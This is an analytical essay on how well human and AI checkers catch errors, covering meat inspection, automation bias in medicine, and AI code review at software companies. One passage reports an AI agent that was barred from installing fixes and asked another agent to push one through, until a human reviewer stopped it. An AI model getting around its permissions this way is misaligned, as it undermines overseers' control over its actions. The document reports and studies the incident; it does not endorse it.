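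FSIS promised a full evaluation by the end of March 2014 and published one that November. FSIS concluded that the pilot hog plants complied better with sanitation and food-safety rules than conventional plants, had fewer defects unrelated to safety, and did as well or better on tests for *Salmonella*. In October 2019 the agency made a similar system available to any plant that slaughtered market hogs, and removed the limit of 1,106 hogs an hour for plants that adopted the system.

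A union of food workers sued. In March 2021 a federal court restored the speed limit because FSIS had invited comments on worker safety and then failed to consider them. The court left the new inspection system in place and did not find that faster lines made pork less safe. The USDA Office of Inspector General had already found, in *FSIS Rulemaking Process for the Proposed Rule* (2020), that FSIS had not taken adequate steps to make sure its data on worker injuries were reliable. According to Feedstuffs, FSIS replied that it had not used its analysis of those data as a basis for the rule.

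From 2022, FSIS let six plants run faster again under temporary waivers, at up to 1,450 hogs an hour, or one every 2.5 seconds, compared with one every 3.3 seconds at the normal limit. The agency then compared how often inspectors found violations at these six plants and at large conventional ones. The table gives violations as a percentage of checks. In the earlier period, the six plants had no speed limit. A HACCP plan is a plant's written account of its food-safety hazards and how it will control them.

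| Rule | Conventional, 2020–21 | Six plants, 2020–21 | Conventional, 2022–25 | Six plants, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sanitation | 5.94 | 0.31 | 5.86 | 0.73 |
| Sanitation procedures | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Sanitation monitoring and corrections | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| HACCP verification | 1.20 | 0.58 | 1.79 | 0.12 |
| HACCP recordkeeping | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
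| HACCP monitoring and corrections | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

FSIS concluded that, apart from recordkeeping, the faster plants often did better. That is true of most rows, although in 2022–25 the six plants also did worse on HACCP monitoring and corrections. But these plants had volunteered for both the new system and the waivers, and they needed a good compliance record to qualify. The difference in general sanitation, 19-fold in the earlier period and eightfold in the later one, is so large that something other than the inspection system probably explains much of it. The six plants might have had newer buildings, or their inspectors might have recorded problems differently. The comparison also depends on inspectors noticing and recording violations, which the auditors had found they did not always do.

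The *Salmonella* tests avoid that problem. The six plants found the bacteria on an average of 1.63% of chilled carcasses, and a national survey in 2010–11 had estimated 1.66%. The similarity is reassuring, but the survey was more than a decade old and its margin of error ran from 0.82% to 2.51%. The plants also collected and analysed their own samples. An inspector cannot see *Salmonella*, so a low rate is little evidence of how well sorters find the abscesses and diseased organs that inspectors used to look for.

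In February 2026 FSIS proposed to abolish the speed limit for plants on the new system, as long as they maintain "process control". The proposal would let government inspectors slow a line if a plant lost process control or if they did not have enough time to examine each carcass. In early May FSIS (2026) was still reviewing 4,437 unique comments on this and a similar proposal for poultry, and Bloomberg Government's *USDA Line Speed Plan Tests Guardrails of Worker Safety Agency* (2026) described the change as a proposal at the end of the month. Until FSIS makes it final, the limit remains 1,106 hogs an hour for plants without a waiver.

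A separate rule took effect on July 20. According to The National Provisioner's *FSIS final rule shifts swine post-mortem inspection to a primarily visual model* (2026), it ended the routine requirement to cut open lymph nodes in the jaw and feel the internal organs, though inspectors can still cut when they think it necessary. At plants on the new system, FSIS had already moved some of the checking from the government to the companies, and the companies' sorters no longer have to do this work either. PolicyRisk's *USDA Tells Pig Inspectors* reports that FSIS expects those plants to need three to five fewer sorters on each line.

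Under "process control", FSIS expects plants to measure their performance, set criteria and act when they fail to meet them, which resembles Deming's replacement for mass inspection. Deming's bolt-makers would know which measurements should make them stop the machine, but FSIS defines process control as a food-safety system "performing as intended" and gives no number that would show when a line is running too fast. The Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) called the standard vague and ill-defined.

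### When producers can manage without an inspector

Yahoo had three advantages that Boeing and the hog plants lacked. Its engineers could learn of a failure soon after they released the code, they could usually fix it by changing the code again, and they had to make the fix themselves, even at night. People who dialled their own telephone calls had much the same advantages.

A mechanic who leaves out a bolt may learn of it months later or never. Repairs to a finished aircraft are expensive, and passengers face the most danger. A slaughterhouse may never find out that its pork made someone ill, because the illness starts days later, when the person has usually eaten other things too. FSIS estimates that ending the speed limit would bring net benefits of $106 million to $408 million a year, nearly all of them to the industry, while most of the harm from an undetected diseased carcass would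 fall on the people who ate it.

The same differences exist within a single trade. A software error that crashes a home page gets noticed almost at once, but one that exposes customers' passwords may go unnoticed for years, and the engineer who wrote it may have left by then. Yahoo's experience is therefore a much stronger reason to let engineers release a new page layout without a separate tester than to let them release changes to the login system without one.

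Three cases are not enough to establish this pattern, particularly when the only evidence for the one success is its executives' word. But the pattern follows from the argument's premises. Workers have little reason to take more care if they never hear about their mistakes or if other people bear the consequences. When repair is cheap, an employer also loses little by misjudging how much more careful the workers will be.

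An employer could test whether workers take more care without inspectors before dismissing any inspectors. It could tell workers that an inspector will now check only a random tenth of their work, without telling them which tenth, and compare the errors in that sample with the errors the inspector used to find. If the inspector had been catching 80% of errors, the error rate in the workers' output would have to fall by about 80% to justify ending the check on the other nine-tenths. Even then, keeping the sample would be sensible, because workers who have become careful under occasional inspection may not stay careful without any.

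## How well people catch errors in AI output

How much an employer loses by dismissing the people who check AI output depends on the share of errors they were catching. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors that reach them, ten times as many get through once they leave. The increase is about 11% if they catch 10%. Many organisations rely on that share being high. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

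We can't learn much about how well people catch errors by asking whether they check. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and many reported checking what AI told them, for instance against other online sources. But the Sydney nurses also checked nearly every dose they were supposed to, and they seem to have caught very few errors that way.

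### Automation bias and justified trust

A reviewer who lets an AI error through has not necessarily shown automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily. Suppose an AI system clears a mammogram that shows a cancer, and the radiologist then clears it too. This is an ordinary oversight if the radiologist would have missed the cancer anyway, and automation bias if the radiologist would have spotted it when working alone but deferred to the AI. If the radiologist had good evidence that the AI was right on 99 in 100 such images, and reasonably spent the time on harder ones, this is well-founded trust, even though the AI was wrong about this image.

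*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) also distinguishes automation bias from complacency, drawing on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. Complacency is relying on the machine's advice in general, while automation bias is adopting a particular piece of advice without verifying it. Parasuraman and Manzey explained both by how people divide their attention.

To tell these apart, researchers need to know what a person would have answered without the AI. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the doctors saw an AI system's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. When the doctor was wrong and the AI right, the doctor switched to the AI's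 answer 64.3% of the time. When the doctor was right and the AI wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time. That second figure would have been near zero if the doctors had deferred blindly, so they were weighing the advice. But they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI contradicted it.

Doctors were much more likely to keep their own answer when they thought none of the sources supported the AI's wrong one. They did so in 23 of 25 such cases, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source supported the AI. These numbers are small, and doctors already inclined to give way may have judged the sources more kindly. Trusting well-sourced answers was also generally sensible, because the AI was right 93% of the time when its sources seemed to support its answer and 66% of the time when they did not.

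### What share of errors people catch

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Dratsch et al., 2023) describes one of the clearest experiments on automation bias. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, though no AI was used. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

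| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong. The table probably overstates the harm compared with having no suggestion, because the correct suggestions must have helped the radiologists. A real product would also be wrong much less often than the 12 times in 40 in this study. But that isn't an obvious reason to expect better checking in practice, because frequent mistakes should have made the radiologists more suspicious.

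Experience gave more protection in a 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

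People can interpret the evidence correctly and still follow an AI's error. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, trainee radiologists saw wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they had categorised the images correctly, they changed the patient's plan to follow the AI.

When AI is very accurate, such harm can be rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. Of these, 477 changed from wrong to right. The AI was wrong in 120 cases, and pathologists adopted its error and lost accuracy in only 12 of them. They may not have caught all of the other 108 errors, because they might have got some of those cases wrong without the AI too.

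*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a 2025 study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in them. They missed false statements and omissions at about the same rate.

Chanda and colleagues' figures also show roughly how well doctors correct an AI system. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases, and the doctors gave the right answer in 31 of those, or about a third. But they also gave the wrong answer in 67 cases where the AI had been right. In total, the doctors made 215 errors alone and 128 with the AI's help, compared with 92 for the AI alone. On these questions, then, the AI's answers were more accurate than the doctors' final ones. The questions were multiple-choice and came from existing medical question sets, some of which may have been in the AI's training data, and doctors with real patients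 can ask them questions and examine them. Still, the results suggest that giving a human the final decision can add errors as well as remove them.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research in which developers skipped critical review of AI-written code and rated it as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary. It also cites a finding that 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests. Neither finding shows what share of errors developers catch when they do review AI-written code.

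People can be just as bad at finding errors in human work. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had inserted. Some errors are hard to find whoever made them, so low detection rates for AI output need not come from misplaced trust in machines.

### People and AI together

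The dermatology result fits a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54) (main findings summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026).

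Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same team published an update, in *AutoAnalysis*, covering 420 papers, all on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They again found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers audited samples of just 30 papers at each stage. But almost none of the studies had been in the 2024 analysis, which makes the agreement between the two analyses more convincing.

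These averages give reason to doubt that adding a person to an AI system that outperforms them improves its decisions. They are weaker evidence about dedicated checkers, because the experiments also included people who created things with AI or divided a task with it. Average scores can also hide differences in how much errors matter. A reviewer who makes ten adequate sentences worse but prevents one fatal dose is well worth employing, even though the average quality of the text has fallen.

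### Why better AI can be harder to check

The people watching simulated radar screens missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the main experiment on this effect, by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people searched images in an artificial baggage-screening task. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an airport-security game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

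Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, explains that people who rarely find a target seem to demand stronger evidence before reporting one and to stop searching sooner. They may also press the "nothing there" button out of habit. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of the images and attribute missed rare targets mostly to drifting attention. Training doesn't remove the problem; radiologists and American airport screeners are both susceptible, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

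Errors are therefore harder to catch when an AI model makes fewer of them. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs and the reviewer catches 60% of them, so 8 get through. If a better model makes only 10 errors but the reviewer catches just 30%, 7 get through. Halving the model's errors has reduced the number that reach users by only one. If the reviewer caught fewer than 20%, more errors would reach users than before.

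The reviewer in this example also catches fewer errors, 3 per 1,000 outputs instead of 12. At the same wage, each caught error costs the employer four times as much. An employer could reasonably conclude that the reviewer is no longer worth the money, but without the reviewer, 10 errors would get through instead of 7.

Rarity alone would probably not cut detection that sharply. In Wolfe's experiment, detection fell from 93% to 70% when targets became 50 times rarer, but here errors have only become twice as rare. Better AI may also make reviewers less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 experiment in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI system evaluated résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. A better model's errors may also be harder to spot, if the obvious ones disappear first.

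Total errors can also rise despite better accuracy if volume grows enough. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a government agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. An employer who tracks only the error rate per output would think performance had improved.

### Whether checkers lose their skill

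A checker who gets used to AI may also become worse at the task without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspicious growths on the screen, and the centres used it only on days they chose at random. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

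Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopy patients. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the fall, and it was too large to attribute easily to chance.

Something other than the AI could still explain the drop in detection. The centres used random assignment only to compare AI days with non-AI days, so the before-and-after comparison wasn't randomised, and the study had no similar centres that never introduced AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have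 been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits.

The patients were also slightly younger after the AI was introduced, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after), which is somewhat reassuring about the most dangerous growths.

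van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, thought that doctors might be directing their attention to other parts of the examination because the AI was dependable at spotting growths. They called this "skill reallocation", and considered it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their own study as hypothesis-generating.

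A later Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped using it. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

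The Norwegian trial had no separate comparison group either, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. So skill loss is plausible but unproven, at least over periods this short. Skill loss would matter more for a checker than for someone who uses AI only to work faster, because a checker is mainly useful when the AI is wrong.

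### Invented citations in court

Some errors in AI output get through because nobody checks for them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a federal court in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. A colleague signed the brief without checking that the decisions existed. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

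The low-prevalence effect doesn't explain this failure, since one short document contained several invented decisions, and a search of a legal database would have exposed them. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and the reply was yes. The second lawyer provided the formally required signature, relying entirely on trust in a colleague. Lawyers for Avianca, the airline on the other side, discovered the problem when they couldn't find the decisions. They had a strong reason to look and did not assume the brief was right.

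### What raises detection

Having people form their own judgment before they see the AI's answer should reduce automation bias, and earlier evidence on copying supports the general idea. In Barchard and Pace's study, students left far fewer errors when they retyped the data than when they compared the two versions by eye. But judging first helps only if people keep their judgment when it is correct. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the doctors all answered first and still abandoned about a third of the correct answers that the AI contradicted. Changing the order also hasn't made people with AI reliably better than AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial from the same year in which doctors' diagnoses improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

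An employer could make the first judgment more useful by recording it and sending any disagreement to a third person, as British breast screening does. But if a reviewer has to do the whole task again, the employer loses most of the time that AI was supposed to save.

Another approach is to plant errors so that reviewers find something more often. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only method that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that scattering known targets through the task, again with feedback, reduced misses. But the benefit depended on how often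 the same kind of target appeared among the planted ones, so planting wrong dates in AI reports might do little to help a reviewer notice a missing symptom.

Planted cases may not be the best use of reviewers' time either. The experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. But planted cases also measure a reviewer's detection rate, as they did for the nurses, and without that figure an employer can't tell whether the reviewer catches 90% of errors or 10%.

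Adding reviewers can increase the number of missed errors if they decide by majority vote. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that groups of people labelling data usually missed fewer targets than individuals did. The exception was a condition in which only 10% of the items were targets and individuals missed more than half of them. If three reviewers each miss 60% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, a majority vote misses about 65%. If a flag from any one of them is enough to stop an output, they miss about 22% but raise more false alarms.

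There is little evidence that giving tired reviewers less work helps them catch more errors. In Wolfe's experiments, making people search more slowly did not improve detection. If a reviewer reads half as many outputs, chosen at random, errors will also be just as rare among them.

Choosing which outputs to review by risk is more promising, as it was for second readings in MASAI. Suppose the better model from the earlier example makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, and software picks out 100 outputs containing 8 of them. Errors are then eight times as common in what the reviewer reads. If the reviewer catches 60% of them, about 5 errors get through instead of 7, with a tenth of the reading. The result depends on how well the software identifies doubtful outputs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same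 target of 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Explanations from the AI can help reviewers or mislead them. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, although this was only an association across different experiments. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this. Sources that seemed to support the AI helped the dermatologists when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Reviewers probably gain more from material that makes a wrong answer easy to disprove, such as a link to the exact passage in a court decision, than from a persuasive argument for the answer.

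## AI checkers in place of human ones

Some organisations have given checking to AI or announced that they would. The evidence from publishers so far is mostly announcements and complaints. Software companies have gone further, and they count outages and withdrawn changes, but those counts rarely isolate the effect of removing the human reviewer.

### Publishers

In June 2023 Axel Springer, which owns the German tabloid Bild, told staff it would part with people whose work AI or other automated processes could do. Fortune (2023) reported that the jobs of editors and proofreaders, among others, would "no longer exist as they do today". Bild also planned to close six of its 18 regional editions and two-thirds of its regional offices (Cooban, *Germany's biggest newspaper is cutting 20% of jobs*).

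This is weak evidence about AI checkers. A paper that closes a third of its regional editions needs fewer proofreaders whether or not it uses AI. The wording could also describe a plan to keep editors to check what AI writes. Even a careful count of Bild's errors before and after the changes could not separate the effects of AI from those of shrinking the newspaper.

In December 2024, the joint editors-in-chief, emeritus editors and all but one of the associate editors of the Journal of Human Evolution resigned in protest at changes made by its publisher, Elsevier. Retraction Watch's *Evolution journal editors resign en masse to protest Elsevier changes* (2024) quotes their complaint that Elsevier had "eliminated support for a copy editor" and often introduced errors that were not in the accepted manuscripts. They said that Elsevier had begun using AI in production in the fall of 2023 without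 telling them. According to NeuroDojo's *Elsevier turns generative AI loose on manuscripts for no discernable reason* (2024), the resulting proofs had no capital letters on proper nouns, including countries and geological epochs, and no italics on species names. The editors needed six months to get this fixed. Mind Matters' *Evolution Journal Editors Resign After AI Takes Over* (2024) quotes their statement that AI processing still changed the meaning of manuscripts, so authors and editors had to check the proofs closely.

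Elsevier replied that it does not use AI in the journal's production process, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier denies AI use in response to evolution journal board resignations* (2025). The two sides disagree about the cause, and an ordinary formatting program could remove capitals and italics as easily as an AI model.

Whatever the cause, the errors entered after the editors had approved the text, so editing the manuscripts more carefully would not have caught them. Hyde's proofreader read a second proof for the same reason. An author will notice a missing capital, as in "africa", at once, but may well read past a small change of meaning.

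### Who still reviews code

In code review, a colleague reads a programmer's proposed change before it becomes part of the code the company runs. The colleague usually writes code too, so they are not a dedicated checker like Yahoo's testers, but the review serves much the same purpose as a copy desk's second reading.

AI now writes most of the code at some companies. Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 filing to go public that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September (Ducellier, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). Google DeepMind reported that month that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026).

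These two figures are closer than they sound, because a change counts toward both percentages if a programmer tells a model what to build and the model writes every line. Neither figure measures checking, since a person can steer a change without reading the result. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* does report that human developers review Google's AI-written code.

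Human code review is hard to sustain as the volume of code grows. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that each Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day on average in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need over 45 hours a day to read the same share at the same speed.

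Review can also decline without anyone deciding to cut it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 changes per quarter in open-source AI projects, starting in early 2024. The share formally reviewed by a human other than the author tended to fall as signs of automation increased. But weighting the figures by contributor eliminated the gap between AI-assisted and other changes, so a few people who submit very large numbers of changes may account for much of the gap. No project could easily find enough volunteers to read everything they send.

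Other organisations have dropped the human reviewer on purpose, for some changes:

- At Meta, a language model sorts the parts of a change into safe and risky categories. The change can go ahead without human review only if the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10 throughout, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026).
- The web company Vercel lets an AI agent review and merge, or accept, 58% of the changes to one of its largest collections of code, which receives more than 400 a week. The average wait fell from 29 hours to 10.9, as Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* explains.
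- Intercom, which makes customer-service software, approves over 19% of its changes with no human reviewer, according to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*. (A pull request, or PR, is a proposed change.)
- Anthropic reserves human review for regulated or critical code and has several AI agents read each change.

All four sort changes by risk, as the MASAI trial sorted mammograms. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, but a change that passes Meta's or Vercel's filter may reach users after only its author, or perhaps no one, has looked at it.

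### What happened to defects

Intercom reports the most encouraging error figures of these companies. Downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% over nine months in which the company doubled the productivity of its research and development staff. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Intercom's releases also doubled. If so, downtime per release fell by about two-thirds.

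Downtime is a much better measure than a count of bugs found, but it also depends on how quickly engineers reverse a bad change. People still reviewed about four-fifths of Intercom's changes, and much else about its engineering was changing at the same time. Intercom's experience is good evidence that a company can drop human review from a carefully chosen fifth of its changes without severe disruption to its service, but only weak evidence that the AI reviewer caught more than a human would have.

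Two other Intercom findings are weaker evidence than they seem. *Review is the bottleneck now*, a post from the software company Rewind, reports that Intercom later withdrew 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend, the part of the software users do not see, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. These rates compare authors rather than reviewers. AI agents also drive over 93% of Intercom's changes, so the few that people still write by hand may be the hardest. The post also repeats Intercom's observation that a human had approved every change behind its past outages. If humans approved every change until recently, this would be true however well they reviewed.

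*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a company study from July 2026, tested whether lenient review was letting faulty AI-written code through. After an AI-written change, the author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week than after another change (the usual rate was 45.5%), but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. Once the researchers allowed for how busy the authors were, the difference in bug fixes was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers could not tell whether a fix repaired the change before it or something unrelated. The study also compared AI-written code with other code, and did not test what would happen if the human reviewers left.

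A company could measure what human review adds by taking changes it considers safe enough for AI review, randomly sending half of them to a human as well, and counting the faults that later emerge in each half. Anthropic already does some of the necessary work. According to Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, people review a sample of the changes that AI has approved, weighted towards the risky ones. The security team also tries to slip malicious changes past new AI reviewers, a form of seeding. Either exercise could yield a detection rate, but Clinton has not published one from either. Clinton does report that the share of changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this may reflect better detection or more errors in the changes.

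Human checks can also stop an AI agent from getting around its permissions, as one of Clinton's stories shows. Anthropic has an agent that investigates outages but isn't allowed to install its own fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked a second agent, which could write code, to push a fix through. The attempt stopped there because a human reviewer still had to approve the change. The agent's workaround wouldn't have counted as a bug in the code, and the fix itself may have been good.

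The *Post*'s editors said copyreaders could do harm, and AI reviewers can too. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that code grew more in length and complexity when programmers adopted an AI reviewer's suggestion than when they adopted a human's. Extra code is not itself an error, and some of it may have guarded against errors, but it gives later reviewers more to read.

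False alarms also waste time. At Honeycomb, a company that makes software for monitoring other software, an AI reviewer reported a "high-severity race condition", a fault in which two processes interfere with each other. Ian Wilkes, a colleague of the code's author, knew that the part in question stored only directory names and that the fault could not occur there. Without him, the author might have added unnecessary protection against it.

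### When models make the same mistakes

If AI writes the code and AI reviews it, the reviewer may miss the errors that the author tends to make. This risk depends on how similar the two models' mistakes are, which researchers have measured mostly with test questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests. On one set of tests, each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same option a third of the time if they guessed at random. The models tested did so substantially more often. The highest rate was 97%, for two closely related Llama models. When both models were wrong, they agreed more often if they shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

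*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found something similar in newer models. When several models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The vote did worse even though at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

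In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three older models also made similar errors when they predicted the outcomes of 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that rise and fall exactly together. Among people, the correlations usually range from 0.1 to 0.3. Some overlap is expected, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face the same surprises, so this alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

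Shared errors weaken a check in two ways: both models get the same questions wrong, and they choose the same wrong answers. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong, and a person reviews only the questions on which the models disagree. If their errors are unrelated, the second model will be wrong on about 10 of the first model's 100 errors and will pick the same wrong option on about 3 of those. The comparison exposes the other 97. If the second model is instead wrong on 60 of the 100, and picks the same wrong option 87% of the time, as in the Colombian test, about 52 errors pass unnoticed. The conditional detection rate drops from 97% to 48%, though both models are as accurate as before.

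The same thing can happen in code review. Suppose a model writes code containing 100 errors, 60 of which come from misunderstandings that the AI reviewer shares. The reviewer finds only 30% of those 60 but 80% of the other 40, for a total of 50. A test on human-written code might have suggested it would find 80. Suppose also that a human reviewer finds 60% of each kind of error, regardless of which ones the AI has already found, and that a second AI reviewer has the same blind spots as the first.

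| Reviewers | Errors that escape, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One AI reviewer | 50 |
| One human reviewer | 40 |
| Two AI reviewers with the same blind spots | about 44 |
| An AI reviewer, then a human | 20 |

A 60% detection rate is generous, given how people did in most of the experiments on AI output. But even a human who found only 30% would leave 35 errors after the AI reviewer, fewer than the second AI reviewer leaves. A mediocre second checker can therefore be more useful than a good one that tends to miss the same errors as the first.

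This is a reason to doubt Clinton's claim that Anthropic's review agents "do not share biases and blindspots" because each has a narrow task, such as looking for one kind of problem. Narrow tasks should help with errors that one reviewer would miss by spreading its effort too thinly. But if all the agents run on versions of Claude, narrow tasks should help much less with errors that the underlying model does not recognise as errors. The evidence on related models supports this, though it comes from test questions rather than code.

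Models used as judges may also overrate work like their own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that such models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled theirs. A company that uses an AI judge to pick its AI author could therefore choose the one whose errors the judge is worst at detecting.

### Errors that people had missed

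The same logic favours using AI to review code that people wrote, because a model's blind spots presumably differ from a programmer's. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's automated reviewer, tested retrospectively on the changes behind past incidents on its chatbot site, claude.ai, would have caught roughly a third of the bugs before they reached users.

That one-third figure is close to a conditional detection rate, since every one of those bugs had already got past the engineers and whatever checks existed at the time. Each bug had also contributed to an incident, so the figure covers errors that mattered. But the company was testing its own product, and the result would be less impressive if the reviewer had also flagged many harmless changes.

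Software that has been in use for years provides evidence on a larger scale. Anthropic writes that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding security flaws, its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important systems. These were escaped errors that human programmers had already had the opportunity to find. There were so many that fixing them, rather than finding them, became the bottleneck.

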